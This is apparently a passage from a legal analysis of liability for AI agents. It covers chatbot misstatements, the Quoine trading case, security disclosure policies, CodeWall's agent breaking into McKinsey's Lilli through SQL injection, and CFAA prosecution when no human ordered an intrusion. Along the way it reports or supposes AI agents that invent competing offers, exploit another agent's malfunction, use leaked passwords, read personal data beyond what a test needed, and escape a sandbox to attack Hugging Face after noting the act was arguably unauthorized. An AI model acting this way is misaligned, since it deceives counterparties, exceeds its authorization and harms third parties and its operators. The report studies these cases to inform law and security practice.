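A's agent also falsely claimed to have an offer from a rival supplier. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows how readily a tribunal may treat a program's statement as its operator's own. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website explained that its policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

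In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, the tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

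The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline argued its case badly and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. Still, there seems to be little reason to hold a company responsible for its chatbot when the company is selling but not when it is buying. If A's agent acts for A when placing an order, it also does so when it invents a competing offer.

American courts have long treated some lies of this kind as deceit rather than ordinary haggling. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. Massachusetts's highest court held that the tenant could sue for deceit if the offer was invented. Lying about how much one is willing to pay usually carries less legal risk, because negotiators expect such bluffing.

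Deceit normally requires that someone knew the statement was false, and nobody at A knew the agent had made it. Negligent misrepresentation doesn't require that knowledge, but American courts often require a closer relationship than that between a buyer and a seller, each looking after itself. B's simplest remedy may be to undo the sale. Under general contract law, an important false statement can justify this even if it was innocent, as long as the other side reasonably relied on it. A might argue that software cannot rely on anything, but if the reply from B's agent counts as B's consent, whatever produced that reply should count as influencing B.

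### Quoine v. B2C2

The one-dollar sale raises a different problem, because A's agent does not merely misinform B's agent but exploits its malfunction. The best-known decision on whose knowledge counts in such a case concerns cryptocurrency. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore and did most of the trading that kept its market supplied with orders. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened after Quoine changed some passwords in April 2017 and forgot to update its pricing program:

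1. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's market gradually ran short of orders.
2. Software belonging to B2C2, a trading company, had too few orders from which to calculate a price. It fell back on a stored one of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, about 250 times the market rate.
3. Quoine's system calculated from the distorted market that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
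4. The purchases were matched with B2C2's offers.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, though the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's agreement with users described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, that let it cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". Quoine had also reserved the right to change its terms without notice. The court still found no term that entitled Quoine to cancel.

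Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Four of the five judges rejected this argument and upheld the contracts. Because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew up to the moment of the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the stored price, and whether he meant to profit from this. Boonen had stored the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he discovered the breakdown only after the trades.

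Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone wrong, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at each deal, and that judges should not add one afterwards.

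The majority's test fits a language model badly. The developer of A's model has never heard of B, and A's employee asked only for the best price, so neither planned to exploit a mistake. The test would count against A if the employee noticed the manipulation and let it continue, but that gives companies a reason not to check what their agents are doing. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that might have "a mind of [their] own". Mance's test is easier to apply to such systems because it does not require finding a person who foresaw the message.

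### The sale for one dollar

A price of one dollar does not alone make a contract invalid, since courts rarely ask whether a bargain was a good one. But B has a strong argument based on mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The California Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract, although the buyer had done nothing wrong. B's position is better, because the price is far more extreme and A's own agent caused the error. A could not rely on *Moffatt* either, because no commercial buyer could reasonably believe that B meant to sell its goods for a dollar, whereas a grieving passenger could reasonably believe a chatbot about a fare discount.

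The Model Law includes an optional article for such cases. It bars a party from relying on an automated action if that party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. Under UNCITRAL's guide, this test concerns the particular action in its circumstances, so B's claim should not fail just because, as A might argue, everyone has known since the Chevrolet chatbot that sales agents can be tricked.

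B can make the outcome more certain through its own terms. Amazon's terms, for example, allow it to cancel an order if an item it sells was listed below its correct price. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard clauses that companies could use when their systems deal with each other, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

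B should also check orders before it ships them. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. If A's agent resold B's goods just as quickly to a buyer who knew nothing of the trick, B might not be able to get them back and might have to seek money from A instead.

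## When does a published security policy authorize an agent to test?

Company B may want some strangers to attack its systems, because outsiders who find and report weaknesses help B. Many organizations therefore publish a disclosure policy, which sets out which security tests outsiders may run and how they should report what they find. Some also pay for useful reports through a bug bounty. They often run these bounties on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent researchers. Companies wrote most of these policies with human researchers in mind. In February 2026, the start-up CodeWall relied on such a policy when it sent an AI agent to probe the consulting firm McKinsey's systems.

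### CodeWall's agent and McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss their work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent got in without a password or human supervision, starting from a domain name. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli accepts commands from other software. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to a database. Lilli's programmers had protected the search text against SQL injection, but the software copied the labels attached to that text straight into its database commands. The agent put its own commands into the labels and used the error messages to improve them. After 15 rounds the database began to return live data.

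By CodeWall's account, the agent could then read 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and the details of 57,000 user accounts. It could also write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts; CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings. An attacker could have edited the prompts to change what Lilli told consultants, though CodeWall does not report that its agent changed anything. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model use.

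CodeWall dates the break-in to 28 February and emailed McKinsey the next day. On 2 March McKinsey closed the open endpoints and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information.

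Both accounts may be true, because McKinsey's denial does not mention its own employees' messages and accounts. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a sceptical analysis, Kiledjian accepts that CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. Kiledjian also complains that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. The figure of 46.5 million could be a count of database rows.

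CodeWall describes its choice of target in two ways. It first says the company "decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it". A few lines later, it adds as a "fun fact" that the agent "autonomously suggested McKinsey as a target", citing the firm's disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Price's account in The Stack partly reconciles the two. He says he asked a model for high-profile organizations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. If that is right, a person set the criteria, software proposed a name, and people at CodeWall accepted it. The agent would then have had much less autonomy than the "fun fact" implies, and somebody at CodeWall would have had the chance to read McKinsey's policy before the attack began.

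### Permission to test and promises not to sue

A published security policy can authorize testing, but many do not. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines".

Some policies provide little more than an address for reporting vulnerabilities. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of NCC Group, a security firm, is "not an invitation to actively scan" the company's systems. Other policies include a promise not to sue. MSCI, which sells financial indexes, agrees not to take legal action against people who follow its guidelines when they submit a report. This protects researchers from legal action by MSCI, but it does not quite amount to permission to test, and it does not bind prosecutors.

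The most generous policies grant permission outright. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* treats research that follows the company's policy as "authorized" conduct under the CFAA. *Level 4 — Full Safe Harbor*, a template for such policies, also waives the owner's terms of service. A company cannot waive a criminal statute, but because liability under the CFAA depends on authorization, the owner's permission has much the same effect. Few large companies seem to go this far. In June 2026, diostatus (2026), a website that grades disclosure policies, found only one Fortune 100 company that did, although it had graded just 22 of the 100 directly from the policy text.

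Lawyers call both kinds of protection a safe harbor, and both apply only within a defined scope. GitHub limits testing to listed sites that it operates, and warns that other companies run some sites under GitHub's domain name. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* exclude any third party's systems and data. A company that adopts HackerOne's standard safe harbor gets a badge on its HackerOne page, but HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide makes clear that adopting it does not change which systems researchers may test, so the badge does not authorize an agent to test everything the company owns.

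Under its member terms, HackerOne (2026) treats researchers as agreeing to a company's policy when they submit a report, after they have done the testing. HackerOne recommends that companies protect good-faith research from the start, whether or not the researcher has accepted any terms, and never withdraw that protection afterwards.

### Whether McKinsey's policy covered the test

CodeWall relied on a policy that McKinsey had posted on HackerOne, but does not quote it in its account. According to Kiledjian, neither CodeWall nor independent reporting confirms that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. If it did not, CodeWall's legal position was weak. SQL injection without permission is plainly hacking, and McKinsey's forensic investigation alone probably cost more than the $5,000 needed for a civil claim.

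Even if Lilli was in scope, the agent may have gone too far once it was inside. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes Anthropic's policy as permitting only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw exists. McGraw Hill's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* tells researchers to stop and report immediately if they encounter personal information. CodeWall's agent wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning when the first real employee identifier appeared. Under a rule like McGraw Hill's, the test should have ended there. Instead, the agent went on to measure how much data it could reach, and combined a second flaw with the first to read individual employees' search histories.

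CodeWall calls all of this "verification-only" and says it accessed the minimum needed to confirm each vulnerability and establish its impact. A tester can often show that a database is open without reading what particular people searched for, though companies do want to know a flaw's impact so they can decide how urgently to fix it. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls it "debatable" whether the policy covered systematically reading a live database with millions of real records, which seems too favorable to CodeWall.

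Third parties' interests complicate the matter further. CodeWall says its agent found more than 266,000 document stores at OpenAI, but does not say whether the agent contacted OpenAI's servers, which McKinsey could not have authorized. McKinsey also has clients who expect confidentiality. In its guidance on disclosure programmes, the Department of Justice advises organizations to "seriously weigh the risks and consequences" before they include sensitive information. A consulting firm that followed this advice might well leave out a database like Lilli's.

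Price's conduct after the test helps his case only a little. He asked McKinsey for safe harbor when he reported the flaw, which was prudent, but someone with explicit authorization would hardly need to ask. He told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended CodeWall's post and agreed on the publication date. This suggests that McKinsey had no wish to sue, and it partly answers Kiledjian's complaint that nine days was too short a wait before publication. It does not show that McKinsey had permitted the test in advance.

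McKinsey has taken no clear position. Its statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party". Read literally, this implies that CodeWall was unauthorized, but the word "other" in a press statement is weak evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* also describes the access as unauthorized, although the only report listed there is CodeWall's own. Price's claim therefore remains possible but unproven. The search histories are the hardest part of the test to defend.

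### Rules for automated tools

A policy that welcomes researchers may still prohibit automated testing. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) sorted the policies of 590 HackerOne programmes by how they treat such testing. It classed 131 as banning it, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, 259 as not mentioning it, and two as expressly allowing it. pwnkit makes a testing agent, and it sorted the policies by matching keywords, which can easily misclassify a ban on heavy scanning as a ban on all automation. Even this rough count shows that an agent's operator could rarely point to express permission.

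NCC Group forbids automated scanners because they might disrupt its servers, and MSCI forbids "automated scanning or testing" altogether. Companies with such rules probably had older scanners in mind, which send the same long list of requests to every system. CodeWall's agent needed 15 rounds of well-chosen requests to exploit the flaw, which is unlikely to slow anything down. But MSCI's wording plainly covers agents too, and a tester who thinks the rule is out of date should ask MSCI to change it.

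Policies that don't mention automation are harder to interpret. pwnkit warns against treating silence as consent. But if an owner has clearly authorized research and set no rule about tools, using an agent probably shouldn't cancel that permission, since the owner can add such a rule at any time.

An agent may also have trouble determining a programme's scope. HackerOne provides a machine-readable list of each programme's permitted targets, but pwnkit found that 23 of the 292 programmes that pay for reports listed no usable targets there and described their scope only in prose. An agent that relied only on the list would skip those programmes, and one that guessed the scope from the prose could attack the wrong system.

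Since 11 May 2026, HackerOne has had separate rules for companies that test through its platform, the *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026). They make a company "fully responsible for all activity" on its behalf, which presumably includes whatever its agents do. The company may not publicize its part in a programme without the customer's written approval, or put credentials or other non-public information from the platform into another company's AI tools without permission. An operator whose agent runs on another company's model could break this last rule just by giving the agent a test password that the customer supplied. CodeWall ran its test before these terms took effect, but companies that run similar tests through HackerOne will now have to follow them.

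### Safe harbors for testing AI systems

Researchers have separately sought protection for tests of AI systems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for such research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if a third party takes action against them over authorized research. The protected work includes probing a model's behavior and trying to bypass its safety measures.

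If company B adopted the safe harbor, a researcher could send B's sales agent manipulative text without wondering whether a model's refusal counts as a closed gate. But the safe harbor covers only AI systems that B owns or controls. B's agent may run on a developer's model, and B cannot consent on the developer's behalf.

The new safe harbor does not authorize AI agents to do the testing, so a company could adopt it and still ban automated tools. It also might not have helped CodeWall, whose agent got into an AI platform through an ordinary database flaw. That kind of flaw fits under HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers websites, APIs and other traditional systems.

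### The Justice Department's policy

A tester without the owner's permission may still avoid prosecution. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer. HackerOne's safe harbor for traditional systems uses almost the same definition of good-faith research.

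Because the definition does not require the owner's consent, the policy could protect CodeWall even if Lilli was out of scope. CodeWall reported the flaw promptly and waited for the repair before publishing. It was also looking for customers, and its account of the break-in ends with an invitation to book a call. But the Department's example of bad faith is extortion, which is very different from advertising. Most security researchers hope for money or reputation, so a rule that excluded everyone with a commercial motive would protect few of them. The requirement to avoid harm is a bigger problem for CodeWall because its agent read so much data.

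The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so it does not bind the states, and the Department can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses that the policy has no effect on civil liability, so McKinsey could have sued regardless of what prosecutors thought.

It may not cover all research on AI either, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop. The definition concerns security flaws, and someone who checks whether B's sales agent quotes higher prices to women is looking for discrimination instead.

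### *Sandvig v. Barr*

A court decision supports researchers who run that kind of audit. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), computer scientists wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job advertisements on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The websites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA and sued the government before they began.

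Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the CFAA's ban on unauthorized access. He wrote that the opposite rule risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". He dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not have been a crime. *Van Buren* supported this reading a year later, and the Justice Department now lists creating fictional accounts on hiring websites among the acts that do not justify a charge on their own.

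A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and the websites could still have sued for breach of contract. But the reasoning should help an auditor who sends a hundred agents to B's chat window, each posing as a different customer, to compare the prices they get. It does not help CodeWall, because SQL injection involves much more than a breach of terms.

### Good faith when an agent suggests the target

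Good faith is a state of mind, which is odd to look for in software. The Justice Department's policy avoids this problem, at least on paper. Its test, as quoted in Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*, is whether the conduct was good-faith research "and the defendant intended" it to be. The defendant would be a person or a company, so what matters is who set up the agent and what they were trying to do.

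For CodeWall, most of that evidence is favourable. Price limited the search to organizations with disclosure policies, and the company reported what its agent found. But CodeWall does not describe anyone checking, before the launch, whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli. It presents the existence of a policy as what kept the agent "within guardrails". Because many policies restrict automated testing, the existence of one is a poor guardrail. The agent's own description of its purpose is also weak evidence, since hackerbot-claw called itself a security research agent too.

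The second part of the definition, about a manner designed to avoid harm, is more promising because outsiders can examine a design. They can check whether the operator's software confined the agent to listed systems, limited its requests, stopped it when personal data appeared and kept a record. pwnkit has some of these controls, including a default limit of two requests a second. It also holds back a report if any address in it is missing from the programme's list of permitted targets. But the agent may already have tested that address by then, so operators need the same check before the agent sends its first request.

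In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that these controls matter more for agents than for older tools because agents are unpredictable in three respects at once: what the model will do, what effects it will have and who will use it. Earlier tools had some of these problems, but other limits reduced the risk. A network scanner could disrupt a power plant, for example, but few people could get near the plant to run one. An agent's user can also replace the model long after the toolmaker tested the agent's safeguards, and a more capable model may get around them.

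Happe and colleagues conclude that people who delegate to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions, and cannot pass that responsibility entirely to the toolmaker or the model's developer. They want a human to oversee any agent that works outside a contained test environment. They also hold that a tester owes the affected company the same disclosure whether a person or a model found the flaw. Their argument is about ethics and does not settle how a court would rule, but foreseeability is a sensible standard. It makes the McKinsey case fairly easy, because CodeWall asked for a prominent target, received one and launched the attack, so it could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. An agent that strays from a permitted system to a forbidden one is a harder case, because its operator may have taken every reasonable precaution.

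A person can oversee an agent without approving every request. Someone watching the attack on Lilli would have learned little from most of the 15 rounds, but two points called for a human decision. Somebody could have read the policy when McKinsey was chosen as the target, and could have stopped the attack when the first employee's data appeared. Happe and colleagues concede that oversight does not restrain a malicious operator, who will approve the attack. They also worry that people who rely heavily on AI tend to approve whatever it proposes.

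Company A could not rely on a disclosure policy that B had published. A's agent sent its manipulative text to get goods for a dollar and opened the customer database with no intention of reporting the weakness, so it fails the first requirement in the definition of good faith. But a researcher might send B's agent the same text with B's permission, and B could not distinguish the two from the message alone. B could ask testers to register in advance and label their traffic, which would make it much harder for an attacker caught sending unlabelled text to claim it was research.

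## Can anyone be convicted when no human ordered the intrusion?

Company A cannot defend its agent's access to B's customer database as research, but a prosecutor would still need to find a person who intended that access. Neither A's staff nor the developer of its model had planned it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "yet no one could be liable under current law".

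### What a prosecutor has to prove

A person commits the basic CFAA offence by intentionally accessing a computer, without authorization or beyond it, and obtaining information. In 1986 Congress changed the required mental state from "knowingly" to "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that the aim was to punish people who clearly meant to get into somebody else's files, not people who got in by mistake or through carelessness. An operator who deploys an agent without thinking about where it might go is careless, perhaps badly so, but did not necessarily mean to get into anyone else's files.

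Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that, at the time of the access, the defendant knew "the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The defendant doesn't need to know the law, so a manager at A who knows that B never gave A a password to its database knows enough. The timing is a problem for prosecutors because B's agent had not yet leaked the password when A started its agent, and nobody at A was watching when A's agent used it.

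Irregular's mistaken attack on a real website shows why knowledge matters separately from intent. Even if a court accepted that Irregular meant the model to enter the target it had named, nobody at the company knew that the supposedly fictional target was somebody's real website, which made the entry unauthorized.

Some lawyers see the CFAA's provision against recklessly causing damage as the way to hold AI companies liable. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be disregarding a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet.

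The reckless-damage offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. If the same rule applied to houses, it would cover a burglar who picks a lock and then recklessly starts a fire, but not a person who recklessly lets a dog into a neighbour's house. A related offence requires no fault for the damage but still requires intentional access. The provision on harmful transmissions doesn't mention access, but it requires the sender to intend the damage.

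Company A would also escape the recklessness provision for a simpler reason. Its agent read B's customer records without changing them, so it probably caused no damage as the statute defines it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence. It could also help the prosecution, because a memo listing the ways an agent might escape proves that somebody had thought of them.

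### The agent as its operator's tool

If an agent is just a tool, its operator did whatever the agent did, just as a person who breaks a window with a hammer has broken the window. A court then doesn't have to ask what the agent intended. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, but it was deciding who had accessed Amazon, not who had intended a crime.

The best precedent for this approach is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which Cohen and colleagues cite. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. It spread much faster than he had planned and disabled machines at universities and military sites. The appeals court upheld his conviction, rejecting his argument that the government had to prove he meant to cause harm. The government only had to prove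 that he meant to enter computers without authorization.

Morris was convicted even though he did not choose each computer and had no control over the program once he released it. His conviction therefore counts against an operator's defense that "I never picked that target." But Morris had written his program to get into computers he had no right to enter, whereas A's employee asked for a good price. If the hackerbot-claw account's profile was accurate, the person behind it set up an agent to find weak projects and attack them, and so looks much more like Morris than A's employee does.

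Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car owner complained that a remote software update had caused unintended damage. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. This was a civil case at an early stage, and it has the same limit as *Morris* because Porsche meant to send the update to the car, whatever it thought the update would do.

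The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because OpenAI did tell them to break into software, though not Hugging Face's. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. But this reasoning requires an unlawful intent, and OpenAI was entitled to have its agents attack software prepared for the test. Similarly, a shooter who aims at a target on a firing range and hits a passer-by may be guilty of another crime, but usually not of murder.

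Treating the agent as a tool works well for convicting an operator who directed it to something forbidden, but it helps little when the agent found its target by itself.

### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face break-in, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

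One agent wrote that its actions were arguably unauthorized, then continued. If a human employee had written that in an email, it would be damaging evidence against the employee and might be against the employer too. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American companies could be convicted of crimes their employees commit in the course of their work. Courts usually also require that the employee meant to benefit the company at least in part, but they have convicted companies that had told their staff not to commit the crime.

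Under this doctrine, a company is liable for a crime its employee commits. But substituting an AI agent for the employee assumes a guilt that the agent cannot have, because it is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. A court would first have to treat text that a model produced as somebody's state of mind, and nothing in the CFAA requires that.

Congress could change that, but a literal version would be harsh. A company might be convicted even after taking every precaution anyone could think of, because careful supervision is not a full defence when a human employee breaks the law. Developers would also have a reason to train agents not to write down their doubts, which are some of the best evidence investigators have.

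Ohm seems to accept part of this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit it in some cases. The comparison with employees better supports the claim that the law should cover such attacks than the claim that it already does.

Two former Justice Department officials are more openly doubtful. Leonard Bailey, who ran the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Kiran Raj, a former senior official who specializes in cybersecurity law, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Raj said an agent might in some sense act intentionally, but thought it would be hard to attribute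 that intention to the company.

Michael Zweiback, who once led the cyber section of the federal prosecutors' office in Los Angeles, thinks prosecution is more feasible. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it can use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Bailey and Raj have the stronger argument on the CFAA. The statute requires intentional access, which reckless testing does not establish, and prosecutors' discretion over whether to bring a case cannot make up for a missing element of the offence.

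### Avoiding knowledge, and having too much of it

A company cannot reliably protect itself by learning as little as possible about what its agents do, because the doctrine of willful blindness treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe that the fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness or negligence is not enough. In that case, a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether the product infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy.

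A manager at A who switched off an alert because it kept reporting leaked passwords would meet the test, but one who never set up any alerts probably would not. Not looking therefore has some advantage, as it does under the majority's test in *Quoine*. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face attack and did not stop the tests. This looks more like misjudging a warning than avoiding one, and they had noticed only internet access, not a break-in at a particular company.

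Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, so it helps prove that a manager knew B had not given permission. It is less useful for proving that the manager intended the agent to enter B's database.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a different comparison. Someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if the owner didn't intend it. Nelson was not sure that AI models really are like unlocked tigers. The comparison fits recklessness or liability to pay compensation, but it doesn't involve blindness, because the owner knows that there is a tiger and that the cage is unlocked. The CFAA doesn't cover that kind of fault.

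Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gives more weight to what companies have learned since July 2026. In an interview with Johnson, Kajunju argued that only the first company whose agents broke into someone's systems could say it didn't know this might happen. Kajunju thinks that after the second, third or fourth case, another break-in is at least "knowing".

This proves that companies know about a risk. The Justice Department's policy concerns the narrower question of whether the defendant knew the facts about a particular access. A delivery company knows from experience that some of its drivers will speed, but that doesn't mean it knows that a particular driver is speeding on a given day, much less that it wants the driver to.

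Kajunju's argument is stronger the more the new case resembles the old one. If a developer ran the same models again on the same apparently impossible tasks, with the same gap in the sandbox, it would be hard to believe that the developer didn't expect another break-in. Courts often treat a result that someone is practically certain to cause as one they intended. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary business like A. OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often in the setup used for its commercial product, so A could say that it learned little about its purchasing agent from the July incidents.

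### Three versions of the leaked password

Suppose a manager at A had written to the agent, "If they let a password slip, use it." The manager would have intended the agent to enter B's system, knowing that B had not agreed. The manager could be convicted much as if he or she had typed in the password, even though someone else's software determined when to use it and the manager never saw it. A could probably be convicted too, because the manager was acting for the company. A vaguer order to get the customer list "somehow" would reduce the manager's legal risk only slightly, since the manager could hardly expect B to hand the list over.

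Suppose the manager gave no such order, but had seen in last month's records that the agent had used leaked passwords at two other suppliers, and left it running because the prices were good. Most people would call this reckless or worse. But two intrusions among several hundred negotiations do not make a third practically certain, so the charge would depend on what a jury inferred from the manager's inaction. A message praising the agent's "initiative" could be enough to show that the manager wanted it to carry on. Without evidence like that, the case could easily fail under the current statute.

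The answer changes if the manager sees the agent inside B's database and lets it continue, because a person at A then knows about the intrusion and chooses not to stop it. That would give the prosecution a far stronger case than anything based on last month's records.

Finally, suppose the agent had never used a leaked password before, and nobody at A had reason to expect it. This is closest to the original example. The employee is not guilty of the CFAA offence, because they asked only for the best price, and nobody else at A committed an offence that could be attributed to the company. The developer may have seen its models do similar things in tests, but it did not intend this access either. B suffers the same intrusion in all three versions, but in this one it would probably have nobody to report for it.

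### What the authorities intend to do

Even a promising case goes ahead only if a prosecutor is willing to bring it. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should use its resources against people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau should not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered and spread.

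Patel's description is narrower than the CFAA, which requires no criminal purpose beyond the unauthorized access. A manager who watched the agent go through B's records and did nothing could be guilty, but would fall outside Patel's description because nobody built the agent for crime. Patel was talking about priorities, though, and did not claim to define the offence. According to Tucker, Attorney General Todd Blanche has said more broadly that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

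Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, may lead to more prosecutions. It directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues note that this specifically includes using agents to get data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose. But an executive order cannot remove an element from a statute, and this one still applies only if the access was illegal. It doesn't address a break-in that no one foresaw, though it covers a manager who ordered one.

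### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) would amend the CFAA to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley announced the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the fullest summary of Hawley's plan. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. Roll Call describes the plan a little differently, saying it would hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

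A manager at A who had read last month's records might still escape conviction if the law requires an operator to know what its agent will do, but would be at serious risk if recklessness is enough. If the break-in was unforeseen, A would probably not be liable under either standard. B could then try to hold the developer responsible, but the current CFAA barely covers developers unless someone there intended the access.

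A developer's liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable precaution. Any company that makes a leading model knows, or should know, that the model can hack, so the knowledge condition would exclude very few developers. OpenAI, which had lowered its models' safeguards for the July tests, could argue that the sandbox was the precaution, and a court would have to decide whether a sandbox with a way out was reasonable.

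When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users can run the model on their own machines and strip out its restrictions. A strict reading of the bill might require precautions that no publisher of weights can maintain, but a lenient one might excuse developers who made no effort. Patel's remark about criminals who alter lawful products applies most directly to this case.

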